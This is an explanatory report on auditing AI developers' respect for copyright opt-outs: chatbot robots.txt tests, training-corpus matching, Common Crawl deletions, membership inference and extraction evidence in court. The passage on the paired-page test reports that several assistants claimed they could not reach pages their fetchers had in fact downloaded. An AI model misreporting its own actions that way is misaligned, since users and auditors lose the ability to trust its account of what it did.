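Chatbots' continued use of text from the closed sites does not prove that anyone violated robots.txt. Crawlers had collected the pages for two months while the sites were open to everybody, and a rule against fetching a page does not require a search engine to delete copies it already has. Nobody could have fetched pages from the offline group during the two weeks, so any text a chatbot returned from those sites must have come from a stored copy. The text from the closed sites could have come from one too.

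IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova returned nothing from sites that were offline but did return content from sites that were closed by robots.txt. This could mean that the chatbots fetch pages live and ignore robots.txt, or that the companies delete their copy when a page disappears but keep it when a rule changes. The two groups also consisted of different sites, and Llama's first-round evidence came from only one site per user agent.

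An auditor can't use the tokens to tell a stored copy from a new fetch, because each visitor received the same tokens before and after the block. The auditor could instead change every visitor's tokens on the day robots.txt changes. An old token in a later answer would point to a stored copy, and a new one would prove that somebody had fetched the page after the block.

### Sites that are closed from the first day

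A cleaner design never gives crawlers an open page to store. Seiden and colleagues mention it as future work, and Cloudflare's test of Perplexity used new domains in this way, though for one company's product. An auditor could extend it to many chatbots by randomly dividing new domains into three groups, with robots.txt in place before the sites go online:

| Group | robots.txt from the first day | Purpose |
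|---|---|---|
| Open | Allows every crawler | Shows whether the chatbot finds such sites at all |
| Closed | Disallows every crawler | Any token in an answer means that somebody fetched a closed page |
| Search only | Allows the main search engines and disallows all others | Separates content that came through a search engine from direct fetches |

Each visitor gets its own tokens, as in the original study. If a chatbot returns a token from a closed site, the auditor can look up which visitor received it and which network that visitor used. The record may show that a search engine or a hired scraper ignored the file, in which case the chatbot's provider may not have fetched the page itself. On the search-only sites, a token served to Googlebot is consistent with everyone having followed the rules.

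The auditor needs the open group because a chatbot that returns nothing from a closed site may be honoring the opt-out or may have failed to find the site. Four of the 22 chatbots found nothing on Seiden's sites even when the sites were open, so they would have appeared to comply in any test of closed sites. The auditor should count only chatbots that return tokens from the open group, and should link to all the sites from the same places so that the closed ones are as easy to find as the open ones.

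*Do Generative AI Assistants Respect robots.txt?* (Lopez-Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) addresses compliance and, according to its subtitle, traces web access "beyond visible answers". Seiden and colleagues place it among a small group of studies that identify the fetchers assistants use to retrieve pages live. These studies don't reveal which crawlers built the indexes that a chatbot searches, but the token method can.

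### The paired-page test

Auditors can give a chatbot a page's exact address so that it doesn't have to find the page. *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*, a test by the trade publication Search Engine World, gave each of 12 assistants its own pair of secret pages on a working website. The site's robots.txt file allowed one page in each pair and disallowed the other. No other page linked to them, so any request had to come from the assistant that received the address. A tester pasted each address into the chat, asked for a summary and the page's unique reference number, and then read the server log.

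ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the disallowed page. The other nine chatbots did, and most of them reported its reference number. Microsoft Copilot's request came through Diffbot, a scraping company, with an ordinary Chrome user agent. Grok used 17 IP addresses in several countries for a single prompt. DeepSeek, which had returned nothing in Seiden's study, fetched the disallowed page once it had the URL. Mistral's assistant identified itself truthfully in its user agent but still fetched the page.

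Several assistants replied that they could not reach pages that, according to the log, their fetchers had already downloaded. An auditor who relied only on the chat would have counted those assistants as honoring the opt-outs.

The nine fetches are good evidence that those assistants ignored the file at least once. The three apparent passes are much weaker evidence of compliance, since each rests on one closed page tested once. An assistant that fetched closed pages half the time would pass such a test half the time. If an assistant fetched every open page and no closed page across 20 pairs, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that its true rate of fetching closed pages was below about 14%.

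ChatGPT's result most needs repeating, because other evidence suggests the opposite. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* recorded no requests for robots.txt from ChatGPT-User and concluded that OpenAI does not honor the file. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because both test sites allowed every crawler and OpenAI could have learned the rules through another of its bots. It may have done so on the working website, which probably had more visitors. Or the assistant may simply have failed to fetch the page that day.

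*Fetch, Read, Reuse* also found that none of the three services read text that appeared only through JavaScript, that xAI read only the first half megabyte of a page, and that OpenAI rejected Markdown and XML files. The reference number should therefore be in plain HTML near the top of the page. Claude-User kept its copy of robots.txt for about an hour, so the rule has to be in place well before the question is asked. Anthropic also kept a record of failed fetches for up to 11 hours, so a page that is broken on the first try can look like one the assistant deliberately avoided.

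### Does robots.txt apply when a user asks?

Operators disagree about whether robots.txt covers these fetches. OpenAI exempts ChatGPT-User, arguing that a person initiates the visits, so they are not automatic crawling. PPC Land reports that Perplexity takes the same position for Perplexity-User. Anthropic makes no such exception, and xAI's documentation doesn't address the question.

The table compares these positions with three measurements: the requests in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Search Engine World's closed pages, and TollBit's data for the first half of 2026. The TollBit figures come from Fernandez (2026), *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt*.

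| Operator | Published position | Requested robots.txt | Closed twin | Sites where the fetcher reached closed pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | File may not apply | Never seen | Left alone | About 50% of European sites that named it |
| Perplexity | File may not apply | Not tested through its API | Left alone | 13% in Europe, 26% in North America |
| Anthropic | File applies | Before 99.9% of page requests | Left alone | 9% in Europe, 26% in North America |
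| xAI | None | None attributable | Fetched | No figure |

Fernandez attributes the gap between ChatGPT-User and Claude-User to the companies' written policies. But Perplexity-User has the same policy as ChatGPT-User and a rate close to Claude-User's. Claude-User's figures are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise, especially the 26% in North America. Impostors using its name and rules that had changed within the past hour could explain some of the discrepancy. PPC Land adds that a low count for a newer agent may mean only that few people use it.

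The operators' best argument is that a fetch on request resembles a person clicking a link. Browsers don't consult robots.txt before they open a page, and the person could have opened it without the assistant. The robots.txt specification partly supports this argument, because it sets rules for crawlers, which it describes as automated clients, and does not mention fetches that a user triggers.

Publishers answer that software receives the page and the reader often never visits their site. *terms.txt* cites a study of Google searches in which users clicked a source cited in an AI summary in only 1% of visits. All major assistants now fetch pages this way. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) calls the exemption a "user-initiated loophole" and says it is unclear whether it will last.

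The comparison with clicking a link holds up well when a person pastes an address and gets an answer from that visit. It is weaker when the person asks a general question and the software chooses which pages to open. It fails when the software stores a page and reuses it to answer other people, which a browser does not do. Operators can fairly reply that reuse reduces traffic to the publisher's server, but that doesn't make the later answers visits by a user. The paired-page test covers only pasted addresses, the case most favourable to operators, so the nine failures would be easier to defend than the same behaviour after a general question.

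An auditor should record whether the user named the page and compare each fetch with what the chatbot's operator had promised on that date. A genuine Claude-User request for a page that has been closed for a day contradicts Anthropic's published statement. The same request from ChatGPT-User is consistent with OpenAI's current wording, even though the publisher's objection is just as clear. Neither statement determines what the law requires, and under the Advocate General's approach in *Like Company v Google* a robots.txt rule may have little legal effect on live retrieval. The rule may still be useful as evidence. FT Strategies, a consultancy that analysed the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers, notes that the file is a dated public record of a publisher's position, which could help in proceedings before a regulator.

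## Checking training datasets for opted-out works

An auditor who can read the training corpus can check directly which opted-out works a developer kept for training, which server logs and chatbots' answers cannot show. Recognising those works is difficult because a corpus can hold billions of documents, stripped of their page layout and often copied from sites other than the author's own.

### Matching by address, hash and fingerprint

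The auditor needs a list of every document in the corpus, with its web address and the date it was copied. The auditor also needs a list of every opt-out, with the date it began and, if the owner withdrew it, the date it ended.

Comparing web addresses is the quickest method. The auditor strips out trivial differences, such as "www" or the tracking codes in shared links, and looks up each reserved site or page in the dataset. This misses copies of articles on other sites, as well as sites that have changed their domain name, and it doesn't work if the corpus makers discarded the addresses. It also produces false matches where the crawler stored a cookie notice instead of the article.

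An exact hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Identical files give identical codes, and changing one character gives a different code. A publisher can therefore send a developer the codes for its articles without sending the articles. The codes rarely match for web text, because developers remove menus and advertisements and sometimes edit the text itself. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes replacing email addresses with a marker before training the Apertus language models. An article that ended with the reporter's email address would no longer match its hash. Hashes work better for files that people pass on unchanged, such as PDFs.

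An approximate fingerprint tolerates small changes. For text, software cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and counts how many runs two documents share. There are two common ways to score the result:

```
similarity  = shared runs / all distinct runs in either document
containment = shared runs / runs in the reserved article
```

A 600-word article has 596 such runs. The scores for three possible documents in a corpus, assuming that no run repeats by accident, are:

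| Document in the corpus | Shared runs | Similarity | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article with one word changed | 591 | 98% | 99% |
| The whole article followed by 5,000 words of readers' comments | 596 | 11% | 100% |
| A 1,000-word blog post that quotes 150 words in a row | 146 | 10% | 24% |

An auditor looking for reserved works should measure containment rather than similarity, because similarity barely distinguishes a complete copy with comments from a short quotation. Deduplication software often measures similarity, so its results are a poor substitute for a containment check.

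Fingerprints miss translations and paraphrases, and they work badly for poems and other short texts, which have few runs. Photographs need perceptual hashing, which turns a picture's pattern of light and dark into a code. A resized copy gets nearly the same code, but a heavily cropped one may not. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes perceptual hashing as one of several tools that each solve only part of the problem.

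### Copies on sites that reserved nothing

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* that filtering a dataset by web address leaves many copies of opted-out works behind. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational pages selected from Common Crawl, and removed every document from sites whose robots.txt barred any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025. They then searched the original and filtered versions for runs of 50 consecutive units of text (50-grams) that also occurred in documents from three large sites.

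| Share of documents with a matching run | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress, a health news site | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The share of documents matching the New York Times fell by only a quarter. The researchers read examples and found that many of the remaining matches were Times articles that other sites had republished. The Medical Xpress matches were text that Medical Xpress had itself republished from elsewhere, and the Stack Exchange matches were mostly references to other websites. So a match does not establish who owns the text, and an auditor who counted every match as a missed opt-out would greatly overstate the number.

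The law is unsettled on whether a developer may use an article whose publisher has opted out if the developer found a copy on a site without an opt-out. Article 4(3) favours the publisher because it lets the rightholder make the reservation, and a blogger who copies the article cannot cancel it. The developer can respond that a reservation must be machine-readable and that no software could detect one on the page its crawler visited. An unauthorised copy also weakens the developer's case because the exception covers only lawfully accessible works. The publisher has a weaker case if the copy is a licensed reprint, because it could have required the licensee to post the same opt-out.

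A developer that obeyed the newspaper's robots.txt has no copy of the article to compare with its corpus, so it can find copies there only if the newspaper supplies the text or fingerprints. Kyrychenko and colleagues add that the databases of protected works are incomplete and split between countries, and that software struggles to tell an original from a reproduction or a legitimate quotation.

### Ten works against one corpus

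Suppose a developer crawled its corpus in March 2025 and trained a model on all of it in February 2026. An auditor samples ten articles from publishers' sites that have a machine-readable opt-out addressed to every crawler. The opt-out for article 3 began in September 2025, and the others began in 2024.

| | Address found | Hash match | Containment | Explanation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
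| 1 | Yes | Yes | 100% | Plain copy | Missed opt-out |
| 2 | Yes | No | 97% | Publisher corrected the article after the crawl | Missed opt-out |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 100% | Opt-out came after the crawl but before training | Depends on the date rule |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 100% | Developer had a licence | No error |
| 5 | Yes | No | 0% | Stored text is a subscription notice | Article not copied |
| 6 | No | No | 99% | Partner newspaper reprinted it under licence, with no opt-out | Copy elsewhere |
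| 7 | No | No | 95% | Blog copied it without permission, with no opt-out | Copy elsewhere |
| 8 | No | No | 24% | Blog post quotes three paragraphs | Quotation |
| 9 | No | No | 98% | Company's press release, taken from the company's own open site | Not the newspaper's to reserve |
| 10 | No | No | 0% | No trace | Article not found |

An auditor who compared only addresses would report five matches, including two clear missed opt-outs. Comparing only hashes would produce three matches, including one clear missed opt-out. Neither method would find articles 6 and 7.

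The auditor leaves out article 3, which nobody had reserved when it was crawled, article 4, which the developer could use anyway, and article 9, which did not belong to the newspaper. Two of the remaining seven articles are missed opt-outs, a rate of 29%. Counting the copies on other sites raises the rate to four in seven, or 57%. If opt-outs declared after the crawl but before training also count, article 3 is added as another missed opt-out, and the rate rises to five in eight, or 63%. With so few articles, the 95% interval for even the lowest rate is about 8% to 64%, but the auditor's choice of legal rules would shift the result of a much larger audit in the same way.

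### Open corpora and Common Crawl's archive

Auditors can do this matching themselves on public corpora such as FineWeb, the larger collection behind FineWeb-Edu. Searching a corpus from scratch takes a lot of computing, so an index, which records where each word or phrase occurs, helps. Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy built one for FineWeb to find problematic content. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list it among their project's publications and also point to a public set of tools for filtering by robots.txt.

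Most of these corpora come from Common Crawl, including all of Apertus's English web datasets. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, put Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's training mix at 60%. Pages that Common Crawl copied before an opt-out stay in its archive, so publishers have asked it to delete them.

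The Times made such a request in July 2023, and that November a spokesperson said the newspaper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. In November 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that many Times articles were still in the archive (PPC Land, *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*). The spokesperson then said the Times understood that Common Crawl had deleted "the majority" of the newspaper's content, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

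Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, replied on 4 November 2025 in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied that the organisation had lied to publishers or collected pages from behind paywalls. He explained that it stores pages in archive files that it cannot edit after publication without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl filters the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. He wrote that a "no captures" search result reflects how Common Crawl builds its indices, not what it stores, and that nobody there had ever called the removals instantaneous or complete.

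The reply reasonably answers the charge of lying, but it largely confirms that the pages are still in the archive. A publisher that searched the index after its request and saw "no captures" would naturally have concluded that Common Crawl had deleted its articles. Developers who download the archive files still get the articles, as do users of corpora that other organisations built from those files before the request.

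An auditor should check Common Crawl's archive files rather than rely on its current index. The index normally gives the file and position of each stored page, so anyone who saved an old copy of the index can look there and see whether the article remains. For crawls after the request, the publisher can search its server log for visits from CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler.

The same check would help with a Dutch case. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports that the anti-piracy foundation BREIN announced, on the day of Skrenta's reply, that Common Crawl had removed two million news articles on request. If Common Crawl cannot edit its files, it either replaced them or only hid the articles, in which case developers who download the archive would still get them.

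In June 2026 Digital Content Next, which represents American online publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop scraping members' sites and remove protected material (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). Tobitt reports that the group's lawyers are considering whether Common Crawl's statements about removal amount to misrepresentation. Another trade body, the News/Media Alliance, objects that Common Crawl's opt-out registry gives no instruction to developers who use the archive, according to Playwire's *Common Crawl is an AI training pipeline publishers are done pretending otherwise*. Playwire does business with publishers and writes as their ally.

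### Applying later opt-outs to earlier crawls

Developers can filter Common Crawl themselves after downloading it, as the Swiss universities and supercomputing centre behind Apertus did. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* recommends dedicated intermediaries that filter Common Crawl openly and keep their filters up to date.

Researchers ranked web domains by how much text each contributed to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and took the top million domains in English and the top million in other languages. In January 2025 they downloaded the robots.txt file of every domain that still responded. If a site blocked any of 11 AI crawlers, or used the asterisk rule to block all crawlers, they removed its pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This cut the English data by about 8% and the multilingual data by about 4%, measured in tokens,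 the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

By the project's counts, 82% of the English documents that at least one rule blocked came from sites that blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, 64% from sites that blocked CCBot, and only 2% from sites that blocked Huawei's PanguBot. If each developer had to respect only the rules that name its own crawler, as the Amsterdam court's ruling on HowardsHome suggests, Huawei could keep nearly everything that OpenAI had to remove. The counts cover far less text than the filter removed, so they probably describe a sample, but the proportions are still informative.

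Apertus's rule is stricter than the Code of Practice, which refers to opt-outs at the time of crawling, but it still misses some opt-outs. The filter did not check domains below the top million in each group, where most small sites are, and it read only robots.txt. The developers treated a missing file as permission, so a newspaper that opted out in 2023 and closed in 2024 would have stayed in the corpus. Checking archived copies of robots.txt could fix that. The filter also cannot find copies of opted-out works on other sites, for the reasons Fan and colleagues' search revealed.

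The project's filter also wrongly excludes some pages. It removed every page of a site that had blocked only one crawler, Bytespider, for overloading its server. It also removed every page of a site whose new owner opted out in 2024, although someone else had written the material in 2014. Outsiders can at least measure these errors, because the project published the code that rebuilds its data.

### What respecting opt-outs costs

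Developers have a reason to resist such filters if they make models worse. Fan and colleagues call the difference in performance between a model trained with opted-out material and one trained without it the *data compliance gap*. They trained small language models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full FineWeb-Edu corpus and another from the filtered version.

The model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% on ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the model trained on the filtered corpus averaged 42.8%. Removing a further 1,158 news sites also made almost no difference. The researchers think smaller publishers and republished articles make up for the missing sources.

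This evidence is weaker than it looks because the filtered model's lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Winogrande questions have two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. Without that test, the filtered model is slightly behind, at 41.1% against 41.4%. Both models were also close to guessing on some of the other tests, and a model that has learned little can't lose much when sources are removed from its training data. Only one model was trained on each corpus, so the variation in scores between identical runs could not be measured.

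The experiment also trained both models on the same amount of text. Each corpus held more than 4 trillion tokens, far more than either model used. The results therefore measure only the effect of losing particular sources. A developer that trains on all the text it can find would also have less text if it honored opt-outs.

Fan and colleagues found gaps in specialised knowledge. The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on questions written to mislead. In a second experiment, they took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion filtered tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without opted-out medical pages. Including those pages raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public-health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. The improvement on biomedical questions did not appear in a shorter version of the experiment, so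 the size of the medical gap is uncertain.

Apertus applied the approach to a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the model came close to the best results among fully open models on multilingual tests. This is good evidence that developers can respect opt-outs and still train a useful large model. It doesn't show how much performance the filtering sacrificed, because nobody trained the same model on unfiltered data for comparison. The loss may also be larger now, since more sites have opted out since January 2025.

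### The public summary of training content

For private corpora, rightholders can rely only on the summary of training content that the AI Act requires providers to publish. Under Article 53(1)(d), the summary must be "sufficiently detailed", and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs.

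The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model and gives the approximate size and type of the training data. The second lists the sources, including public datasets, licensed data, pages the provider crawled, users' data and synthetic data. In the third, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Two of the entries can help a rightholder look for a particular site. Providers have to name each large public dataset, one that makes up more than 3% of the public data used for that type of content. They also have to name their own crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

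A newspaper on the list knows that the provider scraped its site, but not which articles were taken or whether a filter later removed them. It would have good grounds for a complaint if its opt-out began before the collection period and applied to the provider's crawler. If a newspaper is not listed, it learns very little, because a provider that scraped 3 million domains would list 300,000, and the newspaper's site could be among the other 2.7 million. Small shops and blogs will almost always be among the unlisted domains.

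The list of datasets can be more useful than the list of domains. The template doesn't identify individual works, but if the summary names FineWeb, a blogger can search that dataset for a single post. Kochetkov argues that the summary suits regulators better than the people who would act on it. Among the 40 laws, rulings and policy documents he analysed, he found none that creates a general duty to tell authors when a developer has trained on their work.

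## Testing whether a model was trained on opted-out works

A newspaper that finds no sign of its articles in a public dataset or a provider's training summary can still test the model. It can look for statistical signs that the model was trained on an article, or try to get the model to reproduce the text. If the newspaper planted a unique sequence in its pages before anyone crawled them, it can also check whether the model learned that sequence, which gives much better evidence.

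### Scoring a text by its loss

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its *loss* on a text is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8:

```
loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.1 + ln 0.8) / 3
     = (0.69 + 2.30 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 1.07
```

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts in its corpus, so an unusually low loss on a text may mean that the model was trained on it. The simplest membership inference test flags every text whose loss falls below a threshold. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues developed an early membership inference test for classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, so membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

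A low loss can also mean that a text is easy to predict. A standard cookie notice will have a lower loss than a poem even if the model was trained on neither. The auditor therefore needs to know what loss the model would have given the article without training on it.

To estimate whether a model was trained on a work, many researchers compare the work with texts published after the model's cutoff date, when the developer stopped collecting data. But newer texts also mention people and events that the training data could not contain, which raises the model's loss on them and makes older articles look familiar by comparison.

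Suppose a newspaper tests a model that was not trained on any of its articles. Its 2026 articles, published after the model's training cutoff, have an average loss of 2.7. Its 2022 articles average 2.4 because the model predicts older names and topics better. Losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The newspaper treats any article with a loss below 2.235 as training data. Only 1% of the 2026 articles fall below this threshold, so it reports a false-positive rate of 1%. But about 20% of the 2022 articles fall below it, and the newspaper would wrongly accuse the developer of training on them.

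Differences in style cause the same error. An author could compare how well a model predicts a published chapter and unpublished drafts, but the published version is usually more polished, which alone may make it easier to predict.

Auditors can make the texts they compare more similar by choosing ones from just before and just after the training cutoff. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) discusses a study that did this with research papers posted within a month of the cutoff, and simple classifiers could not distinguish the two groups. But the method only covers works from that short period. The official cutoff may also be inaccurate. If the developer last visited the site a year earlier, none of the tested papers were in the corpus.

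### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

To accuse a developer, an auditor has to show that the test would rarely flag a work the developer had not used. Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot show this for a commercial model. The false-positive rate is how often the test would flag a model trained without the work. To measure it, outsiders would have to train such models, but they don't know the rest of the corpus or the training procedure, and they could not afford the training runs.

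Testing many other texts on the one existing model does not show how often a test would falsely flag a particular work. Zhang and colleagues imagine an article on which a model that never trained on it has a loss of 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, depending on randomness in training. The model's loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would never falsely flag those other texts, but it would falsely flag this article half the time.

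Publishing a work also leads other people to write about it online. Zhang and colleagues suppose that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer that removed every excerpt of the books from its corpus would still train on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter, so the model would have a lower loss on the published text than on the Leo Osborne version. For the same reason, a chatbot's summary of a novel is poor evidence that the developer trained on the novel.

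*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that the tests it examined often flagged unseen items that resembled a training item. A developer could discredit such a test in court by running it on similar works that the model was not trained on. News publishers would be especially vulnerable to this rebuttal, because a dozen newspapers may print lightly edited versions of one agency report.

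These objections apply to using the tests as proof. A rightholder with 50,000 articles could still use the scores to choose 200 for a regulator to look up in the developer's records, where a false alarm wastes only one search. Zhang and colleagues accept a similar use, in which a test that takes little effort selects candidates for checks that take much more.

### The strongest tests so far

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, uses real training runs to estimate what a model's loss on a text would be with and without training on it. The tester trains many reference models that resemble the target, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so about half of the models train on any given text. The tester then checks whether the target's loss on that text better fits the losses of the models that trained on it or of those that did not. Suppose the loss averages 2.30 with the text and 2.35 without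 it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 each. A target loss of 2.29 is then about twice as likely if the target trained on the text.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before, training more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on text from C4. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

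With ordinary training, in which the model passes through the data once, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was highest for a model with 85 million parameters (0.699) and only 0.553 for the largest model. With repeated passes through the same data, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. A text that appears on many websites is therefore probably easier to detect than one that appears once.

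Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for a model of that size trained in the ordinary way, 713 were training texts. Random guessing would have found about 500, since half of the pool was training text. The test would be less reliable for a rightholder whose works are less likely to be in the corpus. If only one in ten of the tested works were there, about 22% of the works above the same score would be training texts, and the other 78% would be false positives.

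*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar problem. The proportion of correct accusations was nearly perfect at first, but it fell sharply once the researchers protected their models against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) and assumed that a realistic share of the tested items came from the training data. They recommend using LiRA to rank items rather than to identify a few with certainty.

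Some tests reduce computation by using only one or two reference models, but Hayes and colleagues found one of them weaker than LiRA. Having to train any reference models is still the main obstacle to routine audits, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026). The results from Hayes and colleagues are also a poor guide to how well LiRA would work on commercial models, because they did not change steadily with model size, and Apertus, the open Swiss model, has about 70 times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

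### Planting a sequence before publication

An auditor who prepares before the crawl can create the comparison texts in advance. The canary tokens used to trace live retrieval reveal who fetched a page, whereas here the auditor wants to know whether the model learned the planted text. Zhang and colleagues set out a rank test for this, which a newspaper could run as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same length and format.
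2. Pick one at random, hide it in the code of an article's page, and keep the other 999 secret. Give a notary a sealed record of the list and the choice.
3. When the developer releases a model, measure its loss on all 1,000 strings, with live retrieval switched off.
4. Rank the strings from the lowest loss to the highest.

If the model did not learn from the published string, its ranking can't depend on which string the newspaper happened to pick. Only one string can come first, and the newspaper had one chance in 1,000 of picking it:

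```
P(published string ranks first | no training)        ≤ 1/1,000 = 0.1%
P(published string ranks in the top k | no training) ≤ k/1,000
```

Counting a place in the top ten as evidence of training therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The auditor doesn't need to know what is in the training corpus or train another model. The calculation still holds if a model favours one string for unrelated reasons, because the newspaper had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that string.

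The 0.1% limit on false positives fails if the newspaper didn't choose the published string at random, if somebody leaked the other 999, or if the published string influenced other pages. The last is unlikely because people don't write about a meaningless hidden string the way they write fan fiction about Harry Potter. The limit also applies to only one test. If a publisher tests 50 models, none of which trained on its pages, there is a nearly 5% chance that the published string ranks first for at least one of them. Using 50,000 strings instead of 1,000 would reduce that chance to about 0.1%.

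A poor rank is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the work, because the developer's cleaning software may have removed the hidden text. A model may also learn almost nothing from a string that occurs once among trillions of tokens. Putting the same string on many pages should strengthen the signal, although software that deletes repeated passages might then remove the string.

### Watermarks that leave the text unchanged

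A watermark spreads the planted signal through the whole text. In one method, software secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and chooses green words more often when generating text. A model trained on this text picks up a slight bias towards green words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this bias with high confidence when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. But the method alters the wording, which few novelists or newspapers would accept.

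*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* proposes marking documents with strings made from 121 invisible Unicode characters. Each mark has a cue and a reply, which the software inserts between words in alternating parts of a document. If a model trained on the document, a prompt containing the cue should lead it to produce the reply. The auditor prompts the model with cues from the published mark and from unused marks drawn the same way, then ranks the marks by how often the model gives the matching reply, as in the test with 1,000 strings. The auditor needs only the model's answers, so the method can be used with services that hide token probabilities.

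The researchers tried this on two open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, by fine-tuning them (training the finished models further) on a small collection of blog posts, poems or news articles. The test detected 96.7% of the marked collections without a false positive. With 40 marked documents, 4% of the collection, the models produced the correct reply at a rate above 28% per document.

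These figures probably overstate what a newspaper could achieve against a model trained from scratch, because its articles would make up a far smaller share of the training text. The marks survived six standard cleaning pipelines, including FineWeb's, but the researchers did not consider developers who set out to remove them. A few lines of code can delete invisible characters, and developers have innocent reasons to do so.

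### Making the model recite the text

If a model recites long passages of an article, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues express this as a rough upper limit:

```
false-positive rate ≲ prompts tried / plausible continuations
```

Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 prompts and the model produces a 20-word passage in which any of five words could have fit at each position. There are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible passages, so the chance of a false positive across the 1,000 prompts is about 1 in 95 billion. This calculation treats all continuations as equally likely, so it is unreliable for stock phrases and press-release language. Researchers usually look for at least 50 tokens of distinctive text, and they keep prompts short because a prompt can supply the words the auditor is looking for.

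Zhang and colleagues give an example from the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI. When given the opening words of an article about secret Russian bounties for killing coalition troops, ChatGPT continued with the newspaper's own text.

Failure to extract a work does not show that a developer left it out. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that LiRA had ranked highly, and could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. An auditor would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one. Their model was small, and larger models reproduce more of their training text, especially text that many websites repeat. A local newspaper's report that appeared once is much less likely to be reproduced word for word.

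### Memorised lyrics in a Munich court

*GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, shows how a court can use extracted text as evidence. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to the Munich Regional Court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o without web search. The answers contained altered but clearly recognisable lyrics.

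OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data, so GEMA did not have to prove the hardest part of its case. The court only had to decide whether the models had memorised the lyrics. It compared the models' answers with the originals and ruled out chance as the explanation for the matches because the lyrics were too long and complex.

To support its argument that users can provoke such output, OpenAI gave the chatbot 13 small riddles whose one-word answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddles made GEMA's case more convincing, because GEMA's few simple questions steered the chatbot far less. In the terms of Zhang's formula, OpenAI's prompts, unlike GEMA's, contained most of the answer.

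The judges then held that memorised lyrics are legally a copy, even though the model stores them only as scattered numerical parameters. They compared this with an MP3 file, which also stores a work in altered form. OpenAI had argued that its models only reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. The court accepted that the mining exception covers copies made to assemble a training corpus, but held that it does not cover copies that remain in the model, because those serve no further analysis.

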